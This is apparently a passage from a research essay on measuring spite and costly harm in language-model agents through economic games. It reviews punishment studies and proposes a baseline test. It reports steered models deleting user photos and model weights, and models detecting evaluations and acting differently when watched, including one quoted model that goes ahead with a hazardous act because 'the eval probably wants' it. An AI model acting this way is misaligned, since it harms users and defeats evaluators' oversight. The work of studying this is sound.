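Small models give up points in ways that are even harder to interpret. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on standard games, most of them small enough to fit easily on one consumer graphics card. In the ultimatum game, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B rejected nearly every offer, including an equal split of 100 points. Rejecting an equal split means giving up 50 points to deprive the other player of 50. Inequality aversion can't explain that, and a linearly spiteful responder would do it only if it put a weight above 1 on the other player's losses.

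Yet Gemma cooperated in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a spiteful player would have defected. The models also responded strangely when the payoffs changed. In one version, a responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so it should have rejected anything lower. Of the twelve models, only a version of DeepSeek-R1 set its threshold at 40, and it was also the only one that its developers had trained to reason. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. That choice gave up 30 points and left a stranger richer than Qwen3-8B, so it is hard to conclude much about malice from another model giving up 50 points to make a stranger poorer.

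Newer models are much better at reading payoffs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested whether five of them could tell which of two actions gave them the higher payoff. Four, including Anthropic's Fable and Opus, were always right, and the fifth, Nemotron, was right 99.7 percent of the time. Fable still chose the action that was worse for itself and better for the group in 97.9 percent of the relevant decisions, and Opus did so in 46.3 percent. When a model of this generation lowers its own payoff, the choice is therefore less likely to be an error, though in this game such choices were generous.

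### Punishing unfair players

Models often pay to harm someone who has behaved badly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering. In one game, the model and a partner each had 100 points, and each could give the other 50, which the experimenters doubled. The prompt told the model that it had given and its partner had not, leaving the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. In a second game, the model watched one player take points from another. In both games, the model could pay 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. The table shows how many times out of 100 it did so.

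| Model | Partner gave it nothing | Player took from a third party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

Li and Shirado also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With extended reasoning on, it punished less in the first game and more in the second.

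The price is again 0.2, so these rates look very high compared with those of people in joy-of-destruction games. But the models were reacting to an offense, and they never had the option of harming someone who had done nothing. The offender was also richer than the model in both games, so inequality aversion could also explain why the models paid. An α above 0.25 would have been enough in the first game and above 0.5 in the second, where Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives each gap half the weight because there are two other players.

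When Li and Shirado let the same models share 100 points with a partner who had none, their average gifts ranged from 28 to 50 points. A linearly spiteful agent would have given nothing. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people do in the same game. These models' punishment therefore does not seem to come from hostility toward everyone.

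Vengefulness doesn't explain GPT-4o's behavior very well either. In 13 percent of trials, it punished a partner who had failed to give to it, but in 98 percent, it punished a player who had taken from someone else. A vengeful agent should punish wrongs against itself at least as often as wrongs against others. However, the offenses also differed, so GPT-4o may simply punish taking more often than failing to give, whoever the victim is.

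Gemini 2.0 Flash may have chosen punishment only because it was listed first. Li and Shirado listed punishment as Option A in both punishment games and cooperation as Option A in two cooperation games. Across these four games, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A 396 times out of 400. This could mean that it is willing both to cooperate and to punish, or that it has a habit of picking the first option. Such habits can be strong. Bin Tareaf found that swapping only the order of the two actions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. The same habit can't explain the results for GPT-4o or the DeepSeek models, which chose Option A often in some games and rarely in others.

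Reasoning made the OpenAI and Gemini models less willing to punish and much less willing to cooperate. GPT-4o contributed to a group project in 96 percent of trials and o1 in 20 percent. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, notes that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) also found more free-riding among reasoning models. The drop in both punishment and cooperation suggests that these models became more selfish when they reasoned, because a rise in spite would have reduced cooperation but increased punishment. DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret because it never cooperated in 200 trials but still punished non-cooperators most of the time.

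Rejected ultimatum offers suggest much lower spite weights than the punishment rates do. GPT-4o's average minimum was 10 points out of 100. A responder who is indifferent between accepting 10 and depriving the proposer of 90 has a spite weight of about 0.11. DeepSeek-V3 had the same average minimum, but it punished in at least 90 percent of trials at a price of 0.2. Either it treats a low offer as a smaller offense than a failure to reciprocate, or its choices depend on how the prompt describes the harm. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, GPT was even more tolerant and willing to accept $1 in all 100 runs. Three of the four model families in that experiment, all but DeepSeek, accepted less than human responders do.

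### Punishing even slight unfairness

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models and people, with 1,017 people and 1,017 agents created from each of four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). One player divided 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10. An observer with 10 points then decided whether to spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

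All four models punished more than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models usually didn't punish a 15–15 split, but they punished a 16–14 split almost as readily as a 20–10 one. Cost also affected the models less than it affected people, though the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to it more than DeepSeek-V3 did. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was more expensive, which no ordinary motive explains.

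The equal split is a useful control that Li and Shirado's games lacked. The observer had less than the divider, had no reason to fear retaliation, and in some trials could remove all 15 of the divider's points without giving up any of its own. A model with even a weak general taste for harm should have removed them, and a model that strongly disliked being behind would often have had a reason to do so too. The models mostly didn't, which is fairly good evidence against both motives.

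Costly punishment of a 16–14 split is also hard to attribute to envy. Suppose the observer pays 6 points to punish the divider. The observer starts with 10 points, which is 6 behind the divider and 4 behind the other player, or 10 behind in total. Afterward the observer has 4 points, the divider has 0 and the other player has 14, so the observer is still 10 behind. Punishment also makes the split between the other two less equal, widening their gap from 2 points to 14. The models behave as if they had a rule that any unfair division deserves punishment.

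Applying such a rule can still count as vengefulness in Macé and colleagues' broad sense, since an observer who punishes in a one-shot game deters nobody. But the results depend partly on how the researchers set up the task. They gave each agent the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of the human participants, so the agents were to some extent imitating people. They also asked the agents to rate their emotions before deciding. Without those questions, both the models and people punished less, but the questions had a larger effect on every model except o3-mini than they had on people.

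### Punishing the generous

People in some cities punish those who contribute most to a joint project, and one possible reason is revenge for earlier punishment. Language models sometimes punish the highest contributors too, but revenge can't explain the cases where no one has punished the model yet.

Teo had groups of agents play the ten-round contribution game that Herrmann and colleagues used in their study of 16 cities, again with the option of paying 1 token to remove 3 from another player. The agents all ran on Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models that Alibaba has since replaced. Teo compared six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

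To see whom the agents punished, Teo estimated how the punishment an agent received changed with each additional token it had contributed. A positive estimate means that more generous agents received more punishment.

| Model size | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 1.41 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 7B | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 32B | −0.30 | −0.25 |

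In the first round, only the 1.5B and 14B models clearly targeted high contributors. The 7B model punished low contributors at first and high contributors later, and the 32B model mostly punished low contributors throughout.

Revenge can't explain the first-round figures, because agents had no earlier round to avenge. It doesn't seem to explain the later rounds either, because the punishment an agent received in one round was only weakly correlated with the punishment it gave in the next (−0.13 to 0.12 across all sizes).

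A constant spite weight doesn't fit the pattern. Punishment costs the same whoever receives it, so a spiteful agent has as much reason to punish a free rider as a generous player. Envy would produce the opposite pattern, because everyone gets the same amount from the pot, so those who put in more end up poorer. In Teo's example, the deciding agent contributed 10 tokens and the others 14, 8 and 11. The pot pays each of them 17.2, so the agent that gave 14 of its 20 tokens finishes with 23.2 and the one that gave 8 finishes with 29.2. An envious agent, or one trying to catch the leader, would punish the agent that gave 8.

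The remaining explanations are a specific dislike of generous players or a misunderstanding. The prompt makes a misunderstanding plausible. It lists what each of the other players put in the pot, and the model has to give each player a number from 0 to 10. A small model might simply match larger numbers to larger contributions, or mistake the points for a reward. The prompt also doesn't repeat that tokens in the pot benefit everyone, so the model may not have recognized a large contribution as generous.

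Misunderstanding seems a likelier explanation than a settled dislike of generosity, even though the instructions state that each point removes 3 tokens. A settled dislike should survive small changes, but the effect disappears, reverses and returns as the models get larger, and Teo reports that it shifted substantially when the prompt described the punishment as a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". Teo calls the effect unstable and in need of replication. An experimenter could test for misunderstanding with little effort by asking each model who had helped the group most and by letting it pay to reward players as well as punish them.

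Mistaken punishment can do as much damage as hostile punishment. People contribute more in this kind of game when they can punish, but in Teo's experiment the option to punish lowered final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Teo's program recorded unreadable answers as zero, so the agents probably punished more than it recorded.

Bin Tareaf found the same in a similar game with more varied models. For the median model, at least one agent bought punishment in 97 percent of runs. That is less extreme than it sounds, because each run gave four agents ten rounds in which to do it. The median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. At that rate, the average agent also loses 7.5 points to punishment by others, for a total loss of 10 points a round, half of what it receives. Final-round contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could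 compare, and they fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished anyone.

### Destruction after changes inside the model

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) changed the model's internal activity, whereas the experiments above changed the prompt or the payoffs. The researchers recorded this activity while a model processed sentences about painful situations, such as grief, humiliation and repeated failure, and control sentences about fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other topics. They subtracted the average activity for the control sentences from the average for the painful ones to get a "pain vector", a pattern of activity that distinguishes pain from related states. Adding this vector to the model's activity while it works on something else is called steering.

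They then let Qwen 2.5 models press buttons that would delete the user's photos, another model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or the model's own weights. Without steering, the models pressed them in 0 to 5 percent of trials. After the researchers steered the models with the pain vector or fine-tuned them, the rate rose to between 51 and 94 percent, even when pressing the button gave the model nothing in return.

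The unsteered rate describes the models in ordinary use, and it resembles the lowest human rates in costly-harm games. The comparison is rough, because deleting someone's photos is a more serious harm than taking a few euros. Still, the low rate suggests that these models have no general inclination to destroy things when they gain nothing by it.

The steered models were destructive but not obviously spiteful, since they also chose to delete themselves. Tagliabue and colleagues think that steering mostly disrupts the model's tendency to avoid harm. That can't fully explain the behavior, because when the researchers told the steered 32B model to press one of two buttons, one for a harmful deletion and one for a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94 percent of the time. A model that had only lost its tendency to avoid harm should have chosen each about equally often.

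Steering may make the model favor any option that fits the vector's content. The pain vector makes words such as "hurt", "worthless" and "rejected" more likely, and a button that deletes something precious may fit those words better than a harmless one. A sadness vector, which carries related content, also led the model to choose destruction over a button that did nothing. This happened far less often than destructive choices did under the pain vector, where the alternative was a harmless action. Fear vectors and random vectors of the same strength produced far fewer destructive choices, so disturbing the model is not enough by itself to produce the effect. Steering had not simply broken the 32B model either, since it answered 69 percent of factual questions correctly with steering and 68.5 percent without.

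## Reading a hostile preference from an AI agent's choices

Suppose a language model gives up 1 point to remove 5 from another player who has done nothing to it. The choice is evidence of spite only if the model understood the payoffs, cared about the point it gave up, and was neither making a random error nor playing a role that its instructions gave it. Predicting what the model will do in a real negotiation also requires knowing that it would choose the same way when nobody is testing it. Experimenters have similar worries about people, but people almost always prefer 10 euros to 9, and an extra paragraph of instructions doesn't change their character.

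### Understanding the payoffs

The simplest way to check whether a model understands a game is to test it. Saponara and colleagues gave their eight models the comprehension test that people had taken before playing the game about a growing pot. Most of the models passed more than 97 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed less than 23 percent of the time. The two GPT models failed the same question almost every time. All eight models answered without reasoning first, so they might do better if they could work through the numbers.

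An agent that misunderstands a game can appear to have a hostile preference. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models played a prisoner's dilemma in which the numbers were penalties, so lower was better. When the researchers wrote the game in Vietnamese and cut the penalties to a tenth, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have misread the units and maximized the penalties. Someone who saw only the final scores might have thought it preferred to harm both players.

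*Indirect tipping* (2026) describes a fuller check for a different game. The researchers created 100 agents with random histories and asked each one about the rules, the order of past moves and the payoffs. The models did well overall, although most had trouble counting how often an agent had made a particular choice. In a costly-harm game, the questions would cover how many points each player has after each choice, whether destroying earns the model anything, and whether the other player can retaliate. Asking them in a separate conversation is safer, because a model that has just stated who gets hurt may choose differently.

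### Whether the points matter

A spite weight compares another player's loss with one's own. If a model places no value on its points, varying how many it must give up to harm the other player cannot measure how strongly it prefers that harm.

Raising the stakes can't distinguish a model that ignores money from one that is linearly spiteful. A linearly spiteful agent's choices depend on how much it must give up for each dollar the other player loses, and multiplying both players' payoffs by 100 leaves that ratio unchanged. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports GPT-4o's choices when each point was worth $50 and when it was worth $5,000. In sequential prisoner's dilemmas, its average rates for three decisions were 95, 96 and 8 percent at the lower stakes and 95, 97 and 4 percent at the higher ones. We would expect such stability from either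 kind of model. In a trust game, however, one rate rose from 66 to 92 percent.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for motivation more directly. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings were coherent and predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes high in that model's ranking and sometimes low. A panel of three language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

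If the models had wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, they should have written better entries for them. But those entries won only 51.2 percent of the comparisons (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The models could have written better, since a direct appeal for more effort produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time. They also didn't ignore the sponsor altogether, because when the money would go to a plainly harmful cause, their entries won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor.

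A model may consistently pick an outcome from a menu and still do nothing extra to bring it about. This weakens the inference from a destructive choice to a motive that would drive behavior elsewhere. It doesn't show that the choice was meaningless, because an agent in a negotiation often needs only to pick a harmful option that is already available, as in a costly-harm game. The models may also have given the promised funding little weight because it was imaginary. A researcher could test for a stronger motive by making the harm require effort, for example by letting a model reduce another agent's score only if it first solves five extra problems.

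### What models report about themselves

Asking a model whether it is hostile would be much easier than inferring hostility from its choices. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared models' self-reports with their choices, though for altruism rather than spite. The 24 models rated their own altruism on a 15-item questionnaire and made 17 forced choices, three times each, such as whether someone with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5 percent of the scale, while they chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time.

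Andric concludes that models overestimate their own altruism, but their self-ratings and their rates of altruistic choice measure different things. A person who refused to give away all of their $100 could still reasonably agree with most statements on an altruism questionnaire. The correlation between the two measures across models avoids this problem. It was 0.36, which is not significantly different from zero, but with only 24 models the true value could lie between about −0.04 and 0.66. Self-reports may therefore carry some information, though not enough to trust for a single model. For example, Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89 percent and chose altruistically 56 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81 percent and chose altruistically 85 percent of the time.

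Andric told the models they were advising a friend, so their choices measure what they recommend to others, which may differ from what they would do as players. In a pilot with a balanced third option, every model chose it every time. Doing nothing may be just as safe an answer in a costly-harm game. If so, a model's record of never choosing harm could reflect a habit of picking whatever looks least objectionable.

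### Estimating values and mistakes together

Even a model that understands the game makes some choices it would not make again. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate a model's values and its errors at the same time. They call their method the Preference-Behavior Model. One part of it is a utility function, which in simplified notation is

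u = w[(1 − a)x + a·y] − g·|x − y| + v·E

As before, x is the agent's own payoff and y is the other player's. The weight w is how much the agent cares about money, and the altruism weight a is the share of that concern that goes to the other player. The weight g measures dislike of a gap between the payoffs and is negative for an agent that likes gaps. E is an effect on the environment, which the researchers added as a competing concern, and v is its weight. The absolute values of w, g and v add up to 1.

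The other part describes how the agent turns utilities into choices. A perfectly precise agent always picks the best option, and a less precise one picks it more often than the others. Abels and colleagues measure utility in units of ten tokens, so one token is worth 0.1 to a purely selfish agent. With a precision of 20, such an agent would choose an extra token over nothing about 88 percent of the time. With a precision of 0, it would do so half the time. The agent may also lapse and choose at random regardless of the stakes, repeat its previous action out of habit, discount later rounds, or look only one round ahead.

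For any set of values and error rates, the method assigns a probability to each choice the agent made. The product of these probabilities measures how well that set explains the whole record, and the researchers combine it with a mild initial assumption that errors are rare. A single stingy contribution to a joint project could come from selfishness or from a failure to look ahead, but the two explanations predict different patterns over hundreds of different scenarios. Repeating the same question also helps, because an agent that keeps changing its answer is imprecise whatever it values.

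Abels and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three games: contributing to a joint project, contributing to prevent a shared loss, and drawing on a shared resource. Each game had 500 scenarios of one to five rounds, and the researchers repeated 100 of them ten times. The models knew in advance the rule their partner would follow. Separately, the models completed fifteen tests of social and environmental preferences. Ten were established instruments, including the Social Value Orientation slider, and the researchers designed the other five.

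These tests did not consistently predict how the models played. All three models gave roughly equal weight to their own payoff and the other player's in the tests, but put almost all the weight on their own in the games. Even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, they earned more for themselves than the tests predicted, so poor planning can't fully explain the mismatch. By contrast, values and error rates estimated from one game generally helped predict play in the others.

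This is a problem for costly-harm games, because a single, isolated choice about someone else's money resembles those tests more than the dilemmas. A model that leaves a stranger's points alone in such a game may be less considerate when it has something to win. The evidence comes from three mid-sized models and one wording of each game. The models shifted from generosity to selfishness, not spite, but the method had little chance of detecting spite.

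### Spite that the method cannot represent

The altruism weight a must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out an agent that always values the other player's loss. The gap weight g can still make an agent want to harm the other player in some cases. If we ignore the environment and define r as g divided by w, an agent that is behind puts a weight of a − r on the other player's payoff, and an agent that is ahead puts a weight of a + r on it. The agent therefore wants to harm a richer player if r is greater than a, and a poorer one if r is less than −a. Both can't be true when a is zero or more. The method can represent envy, or a taste for being further ahead, but not spite that persists in both positions, so it also can't represent the rival described earlier, who always cares about the lead.

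A spiteful agent would instead look inconsistent, because the method would treat much of its perfectly regular behavior as noise. In the three earlier choices about paying 1 to remove 5, where the player was level with the other, behind, or ahead, an agent with a spite weight of 0.5 destroys every time. If it faces each choice equally often, the method's best fit predicts destruction two thirds of the time when the agent is level or ahead and one third of the time when it is behind.

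The altruism weights estimated for real models were also near 0, the lowest value available, in all three games. A mildly spiteful model would have received the same estimate. There is no particular reason to think these models were spiteful, but the estimates can't rule it out.

This is easy to fix because the approach does not depend on this particular utility function. If a can fall below zero, the spite weight is s = −a/(1 − a), so a = −0.25 gives s = 0.2 and a = −1 gives s = 0.5. But s stays below 1, so researchers would need a separate, unbounded weight on the other player's payoff to describe an agent that would give up 2 units of its own payoff to destroy 1 unit of the other player's. They would also need games with harmful options, because a record without any opportunity for pure harm provides little evidence about spite under any formula.

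### Acting out a role

Language models readily adopt preferences that a prompt describes. Saponara and colleagues told each model that it had already taken the slider test, listed a real participant's answers as its own, and instructed it to act accordingly. Models given more generous answers were generally less likely to stop the game early and take the larger share of the pot.

Models can also be prompted to play less pleasant characters. Abels and colleagues wrote some prompts describing someone who wanted payoffs to be as different as possible and would accept less money to make them so. When the prompt called for a gap weight of −1, the average estimate from the games was −0.988. A model that gives up points after reading such a prompt is following instructions, so its choices are weak evidence of what it would do without the prompt.

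A cue much weaker than a full character may also change an agent's choices. Teo compared a cooperative version of the contribution game, which called the other players teammates, with a competitive version that called them rivals. Larger models contributed less under the competitive wording, while smaller ones contributed more, perhaps because they didn't grasp what the wording implied. Changing only the label for the penalty also made a difference. The 14-billion-parameter model ended up contributing 5.92 tokens on average when the prompt spoke of assigning "points" and 10.70 when it spoke of "punishment".

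An AI agent should be tested both with a plain description of the game, with no character or goal, and with the instructions it will have at work, which might tell it to bargain hard or to beat the competition. Destroying the other side's payoff does the same harm whether the instructions or the model's own preferences caused it, but if the model does so only under those instructions, the developer should start by rewriting them, not by retraining the model.

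### Choosing differently in a test

A game with two anonymous players, a handful of points and a button that serves no purpose looks like an experiment, and models can often detect this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's output so often stated that it was in a test.

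It is hard to know which way this biases the results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it infers that nothing real is at stake. The second possibility is serious here because, if the other player's points are imaginary, destroying them hurts nobody, and a model that has inferred this reveals no wish to harm by doing so.

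*SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models control simulated robots, contains hints of both effects. When the reasoning of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suggested that it suspected a test, 24 percent of its episodes on hazardous tasks were unsafe, compared with 39 percent otherwise. However, the situations that aroused suspicion may also have been easier to recognize as dangerous, and the researchers found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but then wrote that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and went ahead. People in experiments similarly sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants.

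Attempts to change test awareness directly have also produced mixed results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering it inside models changed their safety-related behavior, but by different amounts and in different directions. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing written thoughts about being in a test had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The role a model plays may also matter. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character described as wary of exploitation complained most about being tested. Each character took the test only once, so this is little more than an anecdote, but it is relevant here because someone might want to test a wary negotiator for spite.

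A partial solution is to hide the game inside ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared realistic simulations with traditional safety tests of GPT-5.2. On three measures, test awareness in the simulations was within 2.6 times its rate in real use, and much closer to that rate than in traditional alignment tests. In a costly-harm version, an agent that schedules computing jobs could spend one of its credits to cancel another team's reservation for a machine the agent doesn't need. But a realistic setting can also give the agent a strategic reason to do harm, since it might think it will need the machine tomorrow. The abstract game and the disguised one have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to run both.

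### A baseline test

Suppose a developer wants to know how spiteful an agent is before letting it negotiate. The agent and another player each have 10 points. The agent can keep all 10 or give up 1, and the effect of giving up the point varies from trial to trial. The other player can't respond. These invented results show what the developer might find.

| What the payment does | Price per point removed | Agent pays |
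|---|---|---|
| Removes 10 from the other player | 0.1 | 6% |
| Removes 5 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Removes 2 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Removes 0.5 | 2 | 4% |
| Nothing | – | 4% |
| Adds 5 to the other player | – | 30% |

The payment is always 1 point, so an agent that is careless, or that prefers acting to doing nothing, has the same reason to pay in every row. The agent pays 4 percent of the time when paying has no effect and 5 percent of the time at a price of 0.2, so only one percentage point might reflect spite. This excess is two percentage points at a price of 0.1 and disappears at 0.5, as expected if the agent puts a small positive weight on the other's loss. If the agent paid to destroy 5 percent of the time at every price, that would look more like a reaction to the word "remove".

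The row in which giving up a point does nothing also tests whether the agent cares about its points. An agent that gave up a point for nothing half the time would be either choosing at random or indifferent to points, and in both cases the number of points it gave up in the other rows would mean little. The last row tests for a general urge to interfere. A single spite weight can't explain an agent that gives up points both to harm and to help, so the developer should check whether the two choices occur under different wordings or against different opponents.

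The subtraction assumes that errors are equally common in every row, which may not be true. A model with a strong aversion to harm might read the harmful offers more carefully and err only 1 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent when the payment does nothing. If it also had a spiteful reaction to 2 percent of prompts, it would pay for harm about 3 percent of the time, and subtracting the 4 percent would give a negative excess. The average can also hide which wordings lead to harm. An excess of one percentage point could mean that the agent destroys once in a hundred trials under any wording, or that it always destroys under one wording in a hundred. The second pattern would be far easier to fix and for an opponent to exploit.

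The developer then changes the circumstances one at a time:

- **Open or hidden harm.** In the hidden version, a random draw might also have caused the other player's loss, and the other player never learns which it was. The agent knows that the draw has already spared the other player, which keeps the price of harm the same as in the open version.
- **Provoked or unprovoked.** The other player has paid 1 to remove 5 from the agent and can't strike again. If the agent started with 15 and the other player with 11, both now have 10, and the agent has no gap to resent. In a comparison version, chance caused the same losses, so any extra destruction after an attack is revenge.
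- **Opponent.** The other player is a person, a copy of the agent, a model from another company, or a member of some group.
- **Wording.** The offer speaks of destroying, deducting or reducing, in different languages and units, with the options in both orders.

A test of provoked harm could use a menu of prices like the one Liu and colleagues used for punishing unfair splits. Niszczota and Grützner's design would suit tests of harm to particular kinds of people. Their participants knew that burning money would benefit nobody, and it would be worth telling models this too.

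Two levels of secrecy, two of provocation and four opponents make 16 situations. Testing each of the six possible effects of paying 300 times in every situation takes 28,800 short conversations. That would be a huge experiment with people but is manageable with a language model.

### How much the numbers can establish

If 5 percent of 300 trials end in destruction and 4 percent of another 300 end in a pointless payment, the one-point difference has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −2.3 to 4.3 points. Shrinking the margin to one point takes about 3,300 trials in each condition, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one-point difference takes about 6,700.

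Seeing no destructive choices is informative but does not prove that an agent's rate of destruction is zero. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The 95 percent upper bound is therefore close to 1 percent. When no destructive choices are seen, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound. An agent with a rate of 1 percent would still act destructively about 1,000 times in 100,000 similar encounters.

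The upper bound depends on the trials being independent. A model that receives the same prompt 300 times may give nearly the same answer each time, so the developer learns about only one prompt. If the 300 trials consist of 30 different prompts with ten almost identical answers to each, the effective sample size is closer to 30, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5 percent. It is therefore better to use 300 different wordings once each than to repeat a single wording.

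*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole games instead of single moves, since moves in the same game are related. A developer could resample whole prompts in the same way. Resampling fails when the data contain no destructive choices, because every new sample also contains none and the resulting interval starts and ends at zero. That study uses one-sided upper bounds when an estimate lies at the edge of its range, and the same approach is right here.

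Unreadable answers should be reported separately. Teo's program counted them as no punishment, while Abels and colleagues asked again up to three times before discarding them. Either rule could hide destructive choices. If 10 of 300 answers are unreadable and the rest are peaceful, the rate of destructive choices in the sample could be as high as 3.3 percent, and sampling error means the true rate could be higher still.

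### After a failed negotiation

Suppose the agent, A, has failed to reach a deal with B, and the developer wants to know why. In the earlier bargaining example, each side has an even chance of winning a fight that would cost it a tenth of the prize, so a selfish A should accept any share above 0.40. If the baseline shows that A regularly destroys at a price of 0.1 but not at 0.2, its spite weight is between those values, and it should accept any share above about 0.43.

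If A had turned down 0.45, spite would be a poor explanation, because A would refuse that much only if its spite weight were above one third. The developer should instead ask whether A overestimated its chances or doubted that B would keep its word. If A had turned down 0.42, spite could be the reason, because a weight of 0.12 is enough and lies within the measured range. The baseline can also help with the example in which A didn't know B's costs and gambled on a large demand. A would take that gamble only if its spite weight were above one third, so an agent with a weight below 0.2 would have asked for less.

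The developer can also rerun the negotiation from the same starting point, once with both sides' costs verified and disclosed, and once with an agreement that neither side can break. A final run could combine both conditions.

| | A deal follows once costs are known and promises bind | Still no deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline near zero** | Private information or distrust probably caused the failure | Look for misunderstanding, or hostility that the baseline missed |
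| **Baseline clearly above zero** | Spite may have made the original problem worse | Spite is a leading suspect |

A developer can also return the agent to the exact moment when the talks broke down, which is impossible with people. The developer could then give it the same price menu for points that have no bearing on the dispute. If the agent pays to destroy B's points but leaves a stranger's alone, the negotiation has probably made it vengeful. Replacing B's last message with a polite refusal, while leaving the offer unchanged, would show how much of the reaction came from B's tone.

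These tests can't detect spite too weak to make an agent choose the option with the lowest price per unit of harm. If both sides had spite weights just under 0.1, the test would miss them, but the bargaining range in the example would shrink from 0.20 to about 0.16, which is enough to prevent a deal in a close case. Adding a cheaper option, such as paying 1 to remove 50 from players who each have 100, lowers the detection limit to 0.02.

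### Hostility that the baseline can miss

Agents tend to choose harmful options at low rates in unprovoked games, but those rates may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves in the middle of a dispute. In the points game of Ramamoorthy and colleagues, Qwen 3 switched to an option that left both players with fewer points only after its opponent had made an aggressive move. A test that ended before that move would have missed the switch, whatever its motive. Adding one scripted insult or attack may not be enough, because real negotiations can contain dozens of broken promises and a short test samples very few of the ways an opponent can provoke an agent.

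Treatment can also depend sharply on who the other person is. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models could share any amount of 30 cents with a person described as making either "Bayesian" judgments, based on statistical likelihood, or "egalitarian" ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always gave the Bayesian nothing and the egalitarian 15 cents. People's median gifts showed the same difference, while GPT-4o's median was 15 cents for both. Keeping one's own money isn't costly harm, and an agent that gives nothing may just be selfish toward people it disapproves of. But a test of spite that included only the egalitarian would have missed how differently Claude treated the Bayesian.

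A developer can add more groups to the list of opponents, but only groups the developer thinks of. Niszczota and Grützner's deciders punished people who had merely used a language model to count emojis. Few researchers listing likely targets ten years earlier would have thought of them.
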